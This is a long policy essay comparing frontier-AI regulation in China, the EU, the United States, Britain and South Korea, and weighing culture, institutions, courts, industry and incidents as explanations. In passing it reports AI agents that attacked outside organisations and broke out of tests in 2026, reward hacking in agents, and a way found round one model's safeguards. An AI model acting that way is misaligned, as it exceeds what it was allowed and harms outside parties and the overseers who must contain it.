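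Some Chinese developers have recently become more careful. GLM-5.3 was released in stages, Kimi has limits on its use for hacking, and Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was working to reduce reward hacking in its agents. A staged release lets a developer find problems while few people have access, but this protection ends once the weights are public.

The content rules do not require any of these steps, and the timing points to other causes. Reports of Moonshot's restrictions came three months after the British and American test and within two weeks of China's draft export controls on hacking tools. Pressure from regulators may well have mattered, but if so, it came from guidance and trade policy.

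CAICT has also expanded its testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. The tests cover the safety of coding models, where CAICT had found weak protection the year before. A certificate gives companies a commercial reason to improve, but companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register.

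### How much to credit to regulation

China's content rules have probably helped Z.ai and Alibaba handle ordinary harmful content. They seem to have done little against hacking, where Chinese and foreign testers found similar weaknesses, and there is no good evidence that they reduce the risk of loss of control. Their effect on chemical and biological weapons risk is the most uncertain. Refusal training could plausibly carry over to these weapons, because such requests are easier to recognise than hacking requests, but China's standard gives companies no reason to check whether it has.

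Western frontier rules do not deserve much more credit for strong safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before any law required them, so the best American results largely reflect developers going beyond the law. The rules have had a clearer effect on what developers publish. The Future of Life Institute found that all five developers with frameworks published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. Over the same period, four of the five weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

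To test the spillover more fairly, researchers could send the same dangerous requests, in Chinese, to a company's filed chatbot and to the downloadable version of the same model. Any difference would show how much the service's filters add. To find out how the rules had changed the model itself, researchers would also have to compare the downloadable version with an open model of similar ability from a country without such rules.

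## Does national risk culture explain the pattern?

The five bodies of rules differ more in what they require than in the dangers they mention.

| | Harms named | Binding? | Main duty for a frontier developer | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI rules | Forbidden content, discrimination, privacy | Yes | Pass content tests and file a public chatbot | 1,245 filed services; action against thousands of products |
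| China: frontier guidance and export controls | Misuse, loss of control | Only the export measures | Register listed exports | Companies have begun to register |
| EU AI Act | Mostly harm to individuals, plus systemic risk | Yes | Test for dangerous abilities, reduce risks, report incidents | Formal questions, no fines |
| US states: frontier laws | Weapons, autonomous crime, loss of control | Yes, though two of the three start in 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | California has sued OpenAI |
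| US federal policy | Cyberattacks, intimate images | Only the law on intimate images | None | One export order, lifted after 18 days |

It is hard to rank countries by caution on this evidence, because each is strict about some dangers and lax about others.

### How a society picks its dangers

People can't guard against every danger, so they have to choose. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that groups worry most about dangers that help to hold the group together.

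Their examples, as The New York Review of Books retold them that year, include a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern. Another example is the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda who must fast for twelve hours between eating vegetables and drinking milk, supposedly to avoid contaminating the cows. The rule prevents neighbouring farmers from keeping cows, so a belief about danger also protects the herders' position.

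According to *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of the field, engineers usually calculate risk as R = P × M, where P is the probability of exposure to a harm and M is its magnitude. Someone who used only this formula would deal with the largest R first. Cultural theory is an attempt to explain why a danger with a smaller R can become a political cause while a larger one gets little attention.

The theory also links the dangers a group fears to how the group is organised. Hierarchies fear changes to the social order, including dissent and crime. Small groups of equals tend to fear a corrupt world outside. For AI, this suggests that China's leaders would fear disorder, Europeans would fear violations of rights, and Americans would fear concentrated power or foreign rivals. The three could differ in this way without any of them being more cautious than the others.

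Much of the table fits this explanation. China's chatbot standard requires twice as many keywords for each political risk as for each kind of discrimination. More than a third of the articles in the EU AI Act concern high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. The US government restricted the use of Anthropic's models based on users' nationality. The Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) also reports that American debate focuses on whether frontier AI could threaten humanity, whereas Chinese policymakers largely see a powerful technology that they can govern.

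The theory has some weaknesses even before one tests it on AI. Douglas and Wildavsky developed it mainly to explain American protest groups such as the Sierra Club, and a country of over a billion people is much less uniform than such a group. The New York Review of Books also objected that some dangers are real. Industrial pollution does make people ill, whereas a herder who eats vegetables doesn't make his cows ill. Similarly, officials may worry about AI and hacking because models have become good at it.

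The theory can also fit opposite results. A hierarchical government that fears disorder ought to be alarmed by machines that escape human control, so a strict Chinese law on loss of control would have fit the theory too. Distrust of concentrated power could likewise lead Americans to restrain either AI companies or the officials who would regulate them.

### Are some nations simply more cautious?

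Research on older dangers gives little support to the simpler and more common claim that Europeans avoid risk and Americans accept it. In *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel (2012) found that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter than Europe's between 1960 and 1990, but that Europe's have been stricter since. The United States was stricter on car emissions and ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, while Europe later banned hormones in beef and restricted genetically modified crops. Fixed national attitudes to risk could hardly explain this reversal.

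In The Regulatory Review (2012), Vogel gives three causes for the reversal. Public alarm became more frequent in Europe, American politicians divided along party lines, and officials on each side of the Atlantic began to fear different mistakes. American agencies tried to avoid restricting something harmless. European officials had been through several scandals that people blamed on weak rules, so they tried to avoid permitting something dangerous and made more use of the precautionary principle.

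Other researchers doubt that there was a general reversal. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Wiener, Rogers, Hammitt and Sand, combines case studies with a statistical comparison. To build that comparison, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues cut and merged nearly 12,000 entries from 403 published lists of risks into 2,878 distinct risks, then drew 100 at random, as they explain in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005).

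Two of the researchers then scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. A risk got +1 if Europe's rules were stricter that year, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. They also recorded how confident they were, so that doubtful scores would count for less. The 100 risks followed these patterns:

| Pattern, 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
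| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards Europe | 21 |
| Shift towards the United States | 14 |
| Oscillating or otherwise complex | 12 |

The average difference between the two sides over all the risks and years was close to zero. The confidence-weighted average moved towards Europe by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five. Three complete reversals among 100 risks would be enough to produce that shift, since each changes a risk's score by 2, from −1 to +1 (3 × 2 ÷ 100 = 0.06).

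The method has limits. The researchers found no regulation on either side for 12 of the 33 ties. They scored laws as enacted, without checking enforcement, and counted every risk equally. Vogel objected that a sample weighted by importance would show a larger shift towards Europe. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied that tobacco and fine-particle pollution are arguably the most important risks in either book, and that the United States has been more precautionary on both since 1990. Only five of the roughly 80 sampled risks that businesses cause showed a full reversal from American to European leadership.

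Vogel may well be right about the prominent disputes, since the two books agree on most of the cases they share. But those disputes can't show how cautious a whole continent is, and the random sample is better evidence on that point. Both books reject the idea that fixed national cultures determine regulation.

The American and European records are still compatible with the selection theory. Europe has been more precautionary about genetically modified food, and the United States about terrorism and the spread of mad cow disease through donated blood. Wiener and colleagues call this selective precaution, but they attribute it mainly to particular crises, people and institutions.

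### Worried publics and strict laws

If national caution explained the rules on catastrophic risk, the countries with the most worried publics should have the strictest rules. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), which surveyed people in 47 countries, offers a rough check. On average, 70% thought AI needed regulation, with national figures ranging from 48% in India to 86% in Finland. The share with at least moderate concern about AI's risks ranged from 67% in China to 87% in Greece.

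The table gives their results for six countries on two other questions, along with each country's law.

| | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | Current safeguards are adequate | Binding safety rule for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 69% | 69% | No |
| South Korea | 49% | 37% | Yes |
| Germany | 37% | 33% | Yes, through the EU |
| Britain | 37% | 33% | No |
| United States | 35% | 29% | In three states, not federally |
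| France | 33% | 32% | Yes, through the EU |

China fits the prediction because its public is the least worried of the six and it has no such rule. The other countries fit it much less well. Germans and Britons gave identical answers to both questions but have different laws. French respondents were the most pessimistic about AI's benefits, yet in 2023 their government tried to keep the EU's duties on frontier models voluntary.

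Americans are among the people most worried about AI in international surveys, so they evidently do not accept its risks as calmly as the stereotype suggests. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 study of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, one of the highest shares. A June 2026 Pew survey put the figure at 52%, up from 37% in 2021. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans were the most likely of any public in its 32-country survey to expect AI to harm their national economy.

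Perhaps Americans fear AI but trust their government even less to deal with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives some support for this. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. But more Americans thought federal rules would not go far enough (41%) than thought they would go too far (27%).

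This distrust depends partly on who is in power. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners, but only 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A settled national attitude to government would not differ this much by party.

The 50 US states allow a comparison within one country. Stanford HAI reports that in every state, more people feared too little AI regulation than too much, but only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Public worry may help such a law to pass, but it isn't enough on its own.

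These surveys leave a serious gap on catastrophic risk. University of Melbourne and KPMG asked about 13 kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, job loss and harmful use, but not specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. Someone who is "concerned about AI" may be worried about losing human customer service. The online samples in some emerging economies also included too many educated city dwellers, according to Stanford HAI.

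### Britain and South Korea

South Korea is evidence against the idea that worried publics produce strict frontier laws. Pew Research Center found that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share among the 25 countries it surveyed. Yet South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks and to have a way of responding to safety incidents. The Act also promotes the AI industry and has rules on labelling and high-impact uses. Like the EU, South Korea addressed catastrophic risk within a much broader law.

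Britain is close to the opposite case. Ipsos' *The British reserve* describes a public more cautious about AI than many others, and the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models. In 2023 Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material. But Britain has no statute on frontier models, and developers submit to the institute's tests voluntarily.

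The selection theory explains Britain somewhat better, because a country could care deeply about children online and less about rogue models. But the British government set up its institute because it was concerned about frontier AI. It noticed the danger early, and a theory about which dangers a society notices can't explain why it chose to study this one without legislating.

### Do publics select different dangers?

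If culture determines which dangers people worry about, those worries should differ between countries. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found little sign of this. People in almost every country studied worried most about either cyberattacks or the loss of human contact. Either bias or environmental damage came last in every country, although the EU built much of its AI law around discrimination and other violations of rights.

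In China, people worried about losing their jobs at least as much as about any other risk. The national chatbot standard lists 31 risks, including subversion and damage to the state's image, but not unemployment. The Chinese rules seem to reflect officials' fears more than the public's.

A defender of Douglas and Wildavsky could accept this, since their theory is about how organisations maintain themselves and need not match opinion polls. The Chinese Communist Party would then focus on dangers to its authority, and EU institutions on dangers to the rights they exist to protect. But this makes "culture" hard to distinguish from the interests of whoever writes the rules, whereas an explanation based on national risk culture needs attitudes that the wider society shares.

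### The rules changed faster than the cultures

Cultures usually change over decades, while governments have changed their frontier rules within two or three years. The EU added requirements for general-purpose models between the 2021 proposal and the 2023 deal, and the US federal reporting requirement lasted only fifteen months.

The American reversal is especially hard to explain by national attitudes. Americans were more concerned about AI in 2026 than in 2021, yet over that period the federal government dropped the only general duty it had placed on frontier developers.

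Attitudes can also change quickly. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that between 2022 and 2024, the share of people concerned about AI's risks rose from 67% to 85% in the Netherlands and from 65% to 79% in Germany. These increases might have encouraged legislators to act, but such large changes in two years look like a response to new technology and news rather than a long-standing national trait.

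### Culture and the form of the rules

The best reply is that a new technology or a frightening incident may determine when a government acts, but culture shapes the rules it adopts. The University of Turku comparison makes a similar argument, linking the EU's rules to fundamental rights, America's to private innovation and limited government, and China's to social stability.

National risk culture is a plausible partial explanation. European negotiators added frontier rules after ChatGPT appeared, but they put them in a product safety law and defined systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights. China asks companies to satisfy officials before a chatbot reaches the public. California relies on published promises, whistleblowers and lawsuits, which suits a country where people often sue companies. Chun and colleagues quote Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament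 who worked on the AI Act, as calling regulation "an opportunity to express our values".

But Europeans disagreed about which values to express. According to Chun and colleagues, the European Parliament brought fundamental rights into a product-safety law against pressure from the Commission. The compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP was reportedly also a compromise, between one side that wanted 10^24 and another that wanted 10^26. If they had chosen the higher figure, Europe would have had the same threshold as California, and commentators might now cite that as evidence that the two cultures are similar.

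Governments also copy one another, which weakens the link between a rule and the culture of the country that adopts it. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP appeared in Biden's order, then in California's law, and then in China's draft export list. Wiener and colleagues found similar borrowing in older fields of regulation, and Vogel notes that California has often modelled its environmental and consumer rules on Europe's.

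Culture might still affect which borrowed ideas a country keeps. China, for example, has proposed using the compute threshold only for exports. But officials might have chosen this simply because China already had a list of restricted exports and only needed to add to it. Existing laws and agencies often predict the form of a new rule just as well as culture does.

### What so few cases can show

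Almost any explanation can fit so few cases. China, the EU and the United States differ in culture, but also in wealth, party systems, courts and the size of their AI industries. Adding Britain and South Korea helps to reject the claim that worry alone produces frontier laws, because one clear exception can count against a general rule. It does little to show how much culture matters, since that would take many countries that are otherwise similar.

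The EU's 27 members aren't independent cases either, so counting them as 27 separate confirmations of a European risk culture would be a mistake. Dutch and Greek developers follow the same AI Act, though Pew Research Center found that people in the Netherlands were among the most willing in the EU to trust the bloc to regulate AI, and Greeks among the least.

Writers on AI policy also tend to infer a country's culture from its laws and then use that culture to explain the laws. The University of Turku comparison cites the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law as evidence of America's reluctance to intervene, then lists that reluctance as one cause of the American approach. One could draw the opposite conclusion from California's 2025 law. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need evidence of attitudes that doesn't come from the laws.

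Surveys provide such evidence, but regulation may also affect people's answers. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 49% of Chinese respondents knew of laws or policies on AI in their country, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with fewer than 17% in most advanced economies. Chinese people may be calm about AI partly because they have heard that the state is regulating it. They may also be reluctant to criticise the state in a survey.

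In a fairer test, researchers would survey the public and officials in many countries before governments start drafting rules. They would ask the same questions everywhere about engineered pathogens, loss of control over AI, discrimination and forbidden speech, then track which of these dangers each country later regulated. If fear of a particular danger predicted later rules on it, even among countries with similar institutions and industries, the cultural explanation would be much stronger than it is now.

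## Do institutions, interests and events explain it better?

National attitudes do little to explain why California regulates frontier models and the federal government does not. Other possible causes are the powers agencies already had, the limits courts set, the interests of developers, the advice of experts, and incidents that pushed officials to act. These causes often act together, so the most useful cases for separating them are those where we would expect them to lead to different rules.

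### Agencies extend the powers they have

The CAC's core job is to control online content, so it had good reason to write chatbot rules that are mostly about content. In *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) traced China's rules from their text back to their origins. The rules on recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao, a news app whose software chose stories for each reader. In 2017 Communist Party officials turned against such apps because the apps weakened the party's power to decide which news came first. Similar alarm over face-swapping videos led to the deep synthesis rules.

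Sheehan describes Chinese policymaking as a funnel with four layers. A change in the world, such as a popular new app, creates a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies argue over solutions, and ministries turn some of those solutions into rules. Ideas can also move back up the funnel. As of 2023, Xi seemed to set the general direction and leave the details of AI rules to others.

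Concerns from outside the party can get into a rule that officials started for their own reasons. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that a 2020 magazine article, drawing on research by Chinese sociologists, caused a public outcry by describing how delivery apps' algorithms were putting riders in danger. Within a year, the CAC had added protections for such workers to its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Companies had influence too. Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis", which sounded less threatening than "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it.

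Those first rules also gave the CAC a reusable tool, the algorithm registry. When its officials first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details". But by the time ChatGPT appeared, they had a working system and some practice, and extending that system to chatbots was easier than inventing another. Sheehan expected that the CAC might lose its lead once regulation moved beyond online content. The October 2026 export controls fit that expectation, since the commerce and science ministries proposed them.

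The EU also had a bill to build on. When ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament was already considering an AI law based on product safety, so negotiators could add a chapter instead of starting again. The Commission's power to recall a model comes from the same product-safety tradition. But product law mostly classifies goods by their purpose, while the systemic-risk rules apply to models because of their capabilities. The tradition therefore explains why negotiators put the frontier rules in this law better than it explains why they wanted those rules.

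California fits this explanation poorly because it had no AI regulator whose powers legislators could extend. They directed incident reports to an emergency office more used to handling earthquakes and wildfires. China also fits poorly, because the CAC could add questions about pathogens to a test that companies already take but has not.

### What American courts allow

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents American legislators from copying much of China's chatbot standard. It also blocks far milder rules. California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, restricted "materially deceptive" images, audio and video about elections, such as realistic fakes of candidates saying things they never said. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, and the satire site The Babylon Bee sued the state. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in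 *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

Judge John Mendez first found that the law singled out speech for its content, because it covered only election topics. It also penalised fakes that might harm a candidate but not fakes that might help one, and it let candidates post labelled fakes of themselves.

California compared AB 2839 to rules against defamation and fraud, which the Constitution permits. Mendez rejected the comparison because the law covered content that was merely "reasonably likely" to do harm. Anyone who received a fake could sue, and Mendez wrote that this let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar".

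The law therefore faced strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The state must have a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means of serving it. In the U.S. District Court's order, Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, citing robocalls that impersonated President Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But California failed the second part of the test. It could have relied on existing defamation laws, banned only false statements about when and how to vote, or paid for public education. Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

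Other content laws have also run into trouble:

- Earlier that month, Mendez struck down a companion law that would have made platforms remove election deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).
- In September 2026, a federal judge found that Montana probably cannot require disclaimers on negative political ads made with AI (MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026).
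- In October 2026, an appeals court temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes after a challenge by xAI (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

These rulings give legislators a reason to leave speech alone and instead ask companies to disclose how they handle severe risks. According to the law firm Akerman, Illinois's SB 315 does not tell developers what their models should say and, much like securities law, leaves the public to judge what developers disclose.

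The history of the state laws fits this account less well. Many states have passed laws on election deepfakes despite the legal risk, so legislators were not avoiding the subject. California's SB 1047 went far beyond disclosure and would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The governor vetoed it after developers objected, and the weaker SB 53 followed. Industry opposition therefore probably explains the retreat to disclosure better than constitutional limits do.

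Disclosure laws may not be safe in court either. xAI has challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three standards that a court might apply to a law that makes a company publish something:

| Standard | When it applies | What the state must show |
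|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a law no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

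On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal applied the intermediate standard and refused to suspend AB 2013. But Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California.

That court's earlier decisions could be used to argue both for and against SB 53. It blocked a law that made online services report on the risks they posed to children, because companies had to give opinions on what was harmful. SB 53's published risk assessments also require judgement. In another case, however, the court suggested that a state could make companies disclose policies they already have, and publishing a safety framework is close to that.

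A broad win for xAI could undo the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Campaigners quoted in the article think this is unlikely. If it happened, free-speech law would have removed the catastrophic-risk rules it supposedly encouraged.

### Developers and national rivalry

A government with leading AI developers may hesitate to burden them, especially if it thinks a rival is ahead. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that China fits this pattern, with the Communist Party tightening control when it feels technologically strong and relaxing it when it feels weak.

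| Period | Technology and economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Trying to catch up; growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first binding rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer chatbot rules, national AI law delayed |
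| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's success, but with a weak economy | Mixed |

The chatbot rules of 2023 are the clearest example. The CAC wrote its strict April draft much as it had written earlier rules. But ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% that June. Scholars published proposals for softening the draft, and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final text in July included many of the scholars' proposals. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, signed it second, after the CAC. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, titled an analysis with a party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

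This explains the strictness of Chinese rules better than their subject matter. Even while China was behind, regulators kept nearly all of the list of banned political content. When confidence returned in 2025, they introduced labels for AI-generated content, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports, but regulators did not require tests for dangerous abilities. Singer and Sheehan also defined their four periods already knowing the outcomes, so the next few years will be a better test of the pattern.

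Rivalry with China is a common argument in American politics too. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, wants a single federal law to override state laws and argues that regulation helps China. Its funders include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with 25 million dollars each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, with 25 million between them (Gage, 2026, in *The AI factions*).

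These donors got less for their money in the November 2026 midterms than they might have hoped. Before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a backlash in both parties was making such groups change tactics. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the groups backed lost. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the crypto and AI industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

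The industry also faced organised opponents. By Gage's count, groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent 44.4 million dollars, while Leading the Future and its allies spent 27.9 million. But the industry can lose elections and still have influence, because companies also lobby the winners, as they did before the veto of SB 1047.

California is the hardest case for this explanation. It has 32 of the world's top AI companies, according to Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* (2025), yet it was the first state to regulate frontier developers. This may be because SB 53 required little more of leading companies than they were already doing. Industry influence would then explain why the law is weak, but not why legislators kept trying to pass one.

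### Scientists and advocates

Some of the same people backed frontier AI rules in different places. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, leads the International AI Safety Report and chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice. The Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. This overlap could explain why the texts address the same risks, biological weapons and loss of control, even though surveys give little sign that the public was asking for rules on either.

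China's experts are connected to the same network. Singer and colleagues trace the China AI Safety and Development Association to a small group of scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. International statements and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England made the subject more respectable in China. The association is centred on Tsinghua University, and its experts include Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

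The association has little role in domestic regulation. Singer and colleagues think the government supports it mostly in order to take part in global discussions. They also see signs that its members have influenced Xi's thinking. These experts may well have helped get loss of control mentioned in speeches and guidance, but they have not made addressing it a duty for developers.

Experts had more influence in Brussels because legislators had already created the duty, and those who drafted the Code only had to supply the method for meeting it. In California, SB 1047 did not become law even though well-known scientists supported it. Expert advice seems to affect the details of a rule more than whether a government makes it binding.

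Experts' influence is also hard to separate from officials' choices, since governments decide which experts to invite. Governor Newsom chose the panel that advised him after he vetoed SB 1047, and its recommendations were easier for companies to accept than the bill had been.

### Incidents and official responses in 2026

Accidents often lead to regulation, and 2026 provided several warnings.

| 2026 | Event or official response | Binding on developers? |
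|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts its Mythos model because of its hacking ability | – |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with three more developers | No |
| 2 June | President Trump orders a framework for early government access to models | No |
| 12 June | After a report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Yes, on one company, for 18 days |
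| July | OpenAI, then Anthropic, discloses that its models attacked outside organisations during tests | – |
| 24 August | The EU's AI Office sends formal requests for information | Yes, under the AI Act |
| 14 September | TC260 publishes version 3.0 of its framework | No |
| Late September | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena | Yes, under existing powers |
| 16 October | China publishes its draft export list and requires registration | Registration only |
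| Mid-November | California sues OpenAI | Awaiting a court decision |

The order of events can be misleading because officials had planned some of these steps before the incidents. Legislators had set the start date for the AI Office's powers two years earlier, and TC260 publishes its framework every September. The July incidents came too late to explain why TC260 wrote a third version, though by September the committee could cite cases of models breaking out of tests. The Manus sale and competition with the United States probably influenced China's export list more than escaped agents did.

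The link is clearer in other cases. The June order came about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and Anthropic had worked on it with the government. The export directive followed a specific report about Fable 5. OpenAI's disclosure prompted California's investigation, and the AI Office's questions about containment closely match the July incidents.

None of the binding responses to the July incidents required a new law. California relied on old rules such as public nuisance, and the Commission used the AI Act. Courts can also apply older laws to AI agents. According to Techdirt's *9th circuit* coverage, the Ninth Circuit ruled in early August that a person, not an AI agent, accesses a computer under the federal hacking law. Its writer, Mike Masnick, also objects to calling the agents "rogue", since they were using any means available to pursue goals that people had given them.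 On that view, the right response to the incidents is to hold the companies responsible, which existing law can partly do.

The main frontier laws, by contrast, came before the incidents. The EU, California and New York had adopted theirs before April 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, before news of the escaped agents broke later that month. Congress had not passed a frontier law by early December. The incidents of 2026 led officials to use powers they already had, so laws passed in quieter years are more important than they seemed at the time.

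### Predictions from 2023

In early 2023, ChatGPT was new, the EU had no agreed rules for frontier models, and no US state had passed a law on them. An observer who believed only one of these explanations might have made these predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction in early 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited powers | China extends content filing to chatbots; the EU regulates AI by its use | Right about China; the EU added rules based on what models can do |
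| Free-speech law | US states avoid content rules and require disclosure | States passed both, and courts blocked several content rules |
| Industry and rivalry | Places with frontier developers avoid binding frontier rules | Right about China and, for the most part, Washington; wrong about California |
| Expert networks | Governments that listen to safety researchers adopt binding rules | Right about the EU; Britain and China took advice without passing a frontier law |
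| Incidents | No binding frontier rules until something goes wrong | Wrong; the EU and three US states acted first |

Predictions like these are easy to write once the outcome is known, so the errors are more informative than the successes. Incidents are the weakest explanation for new frontier AI laws, though they explain the timing of enforcement fairly well.

China is the best test of these explanations. It has a filing system that officials could extend, no free-speech law to stop them, respected experts who warn about loss of control, and leaders who repeat the warning. Most of the explanations therefore predict a binding rule on catastrophic risk, but China has none. The fear of falling behind is the main explanation that predicts the lack of a rule, and it also fits China's softening of its chatbot rules in 2023. A shortage of specialist testing could be another reason.

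California and the federal government share a constitution, a rival in China, the same experts and the same incidents, but they differ mainly in their politics. President Trump opposes regulation of this kind, and a federal bill has to win over many more people who could block it than a state bill does. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their laws. But most other Democratic-run states have not followed them, and Illinois's bill had support from both parties, so party control is not enough to explain the laws either.

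The EU's case depends heavily on timing. If the Commission had proposed its AI law two years earlier, the EU might have finished it without any rules on frontier models. Britain had no comparable bill to amend, which may help explain why it acted on its strong interest in frontier risks by creating an institute rather than passing a law.

### Institutions with cultural roots

Few scholars treat culture and institutions as strict alternatives. In Sheehan's funnel, officials interpret a new technology through party ideology before ministries and companies start to bargain. Chun and colleagues also combine the two. Singer and colleagues found that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems but take a different form in each.

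A defender of the cultural explanation can argue that institutions are themselves products of culture. Americans adopted the First Amendment, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* Judge Mendez quoted the Supreme Court's view that it rests on "mistrust of governmental power". The CAC likewise exists because China's leaders believe that the state should guide public opinion. On this view, an explanation based on courts and agencies only describes how culture takes effect.

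The objection is partly right, but institutions can outlast the attitudes that created them and overrule the attitudes people have now. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) reports that Minnesota's legislators voted almost unanimously to ban tools for making fake nudes, with fines of up to $500,000 each time a company allows such use. An appeals court suspended the ban. If the vote reflects what Minnesotans want, the court has overruled public attitudes for now.

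Tracing institutions back to culture also makes the cultural explanation much less specific. Distrust of government dating from the eighteenth century might help explain why American courts protect false political speech, but it cannot explain why California has a frontier AI law and the federal government does not, since both inherited that distrust.
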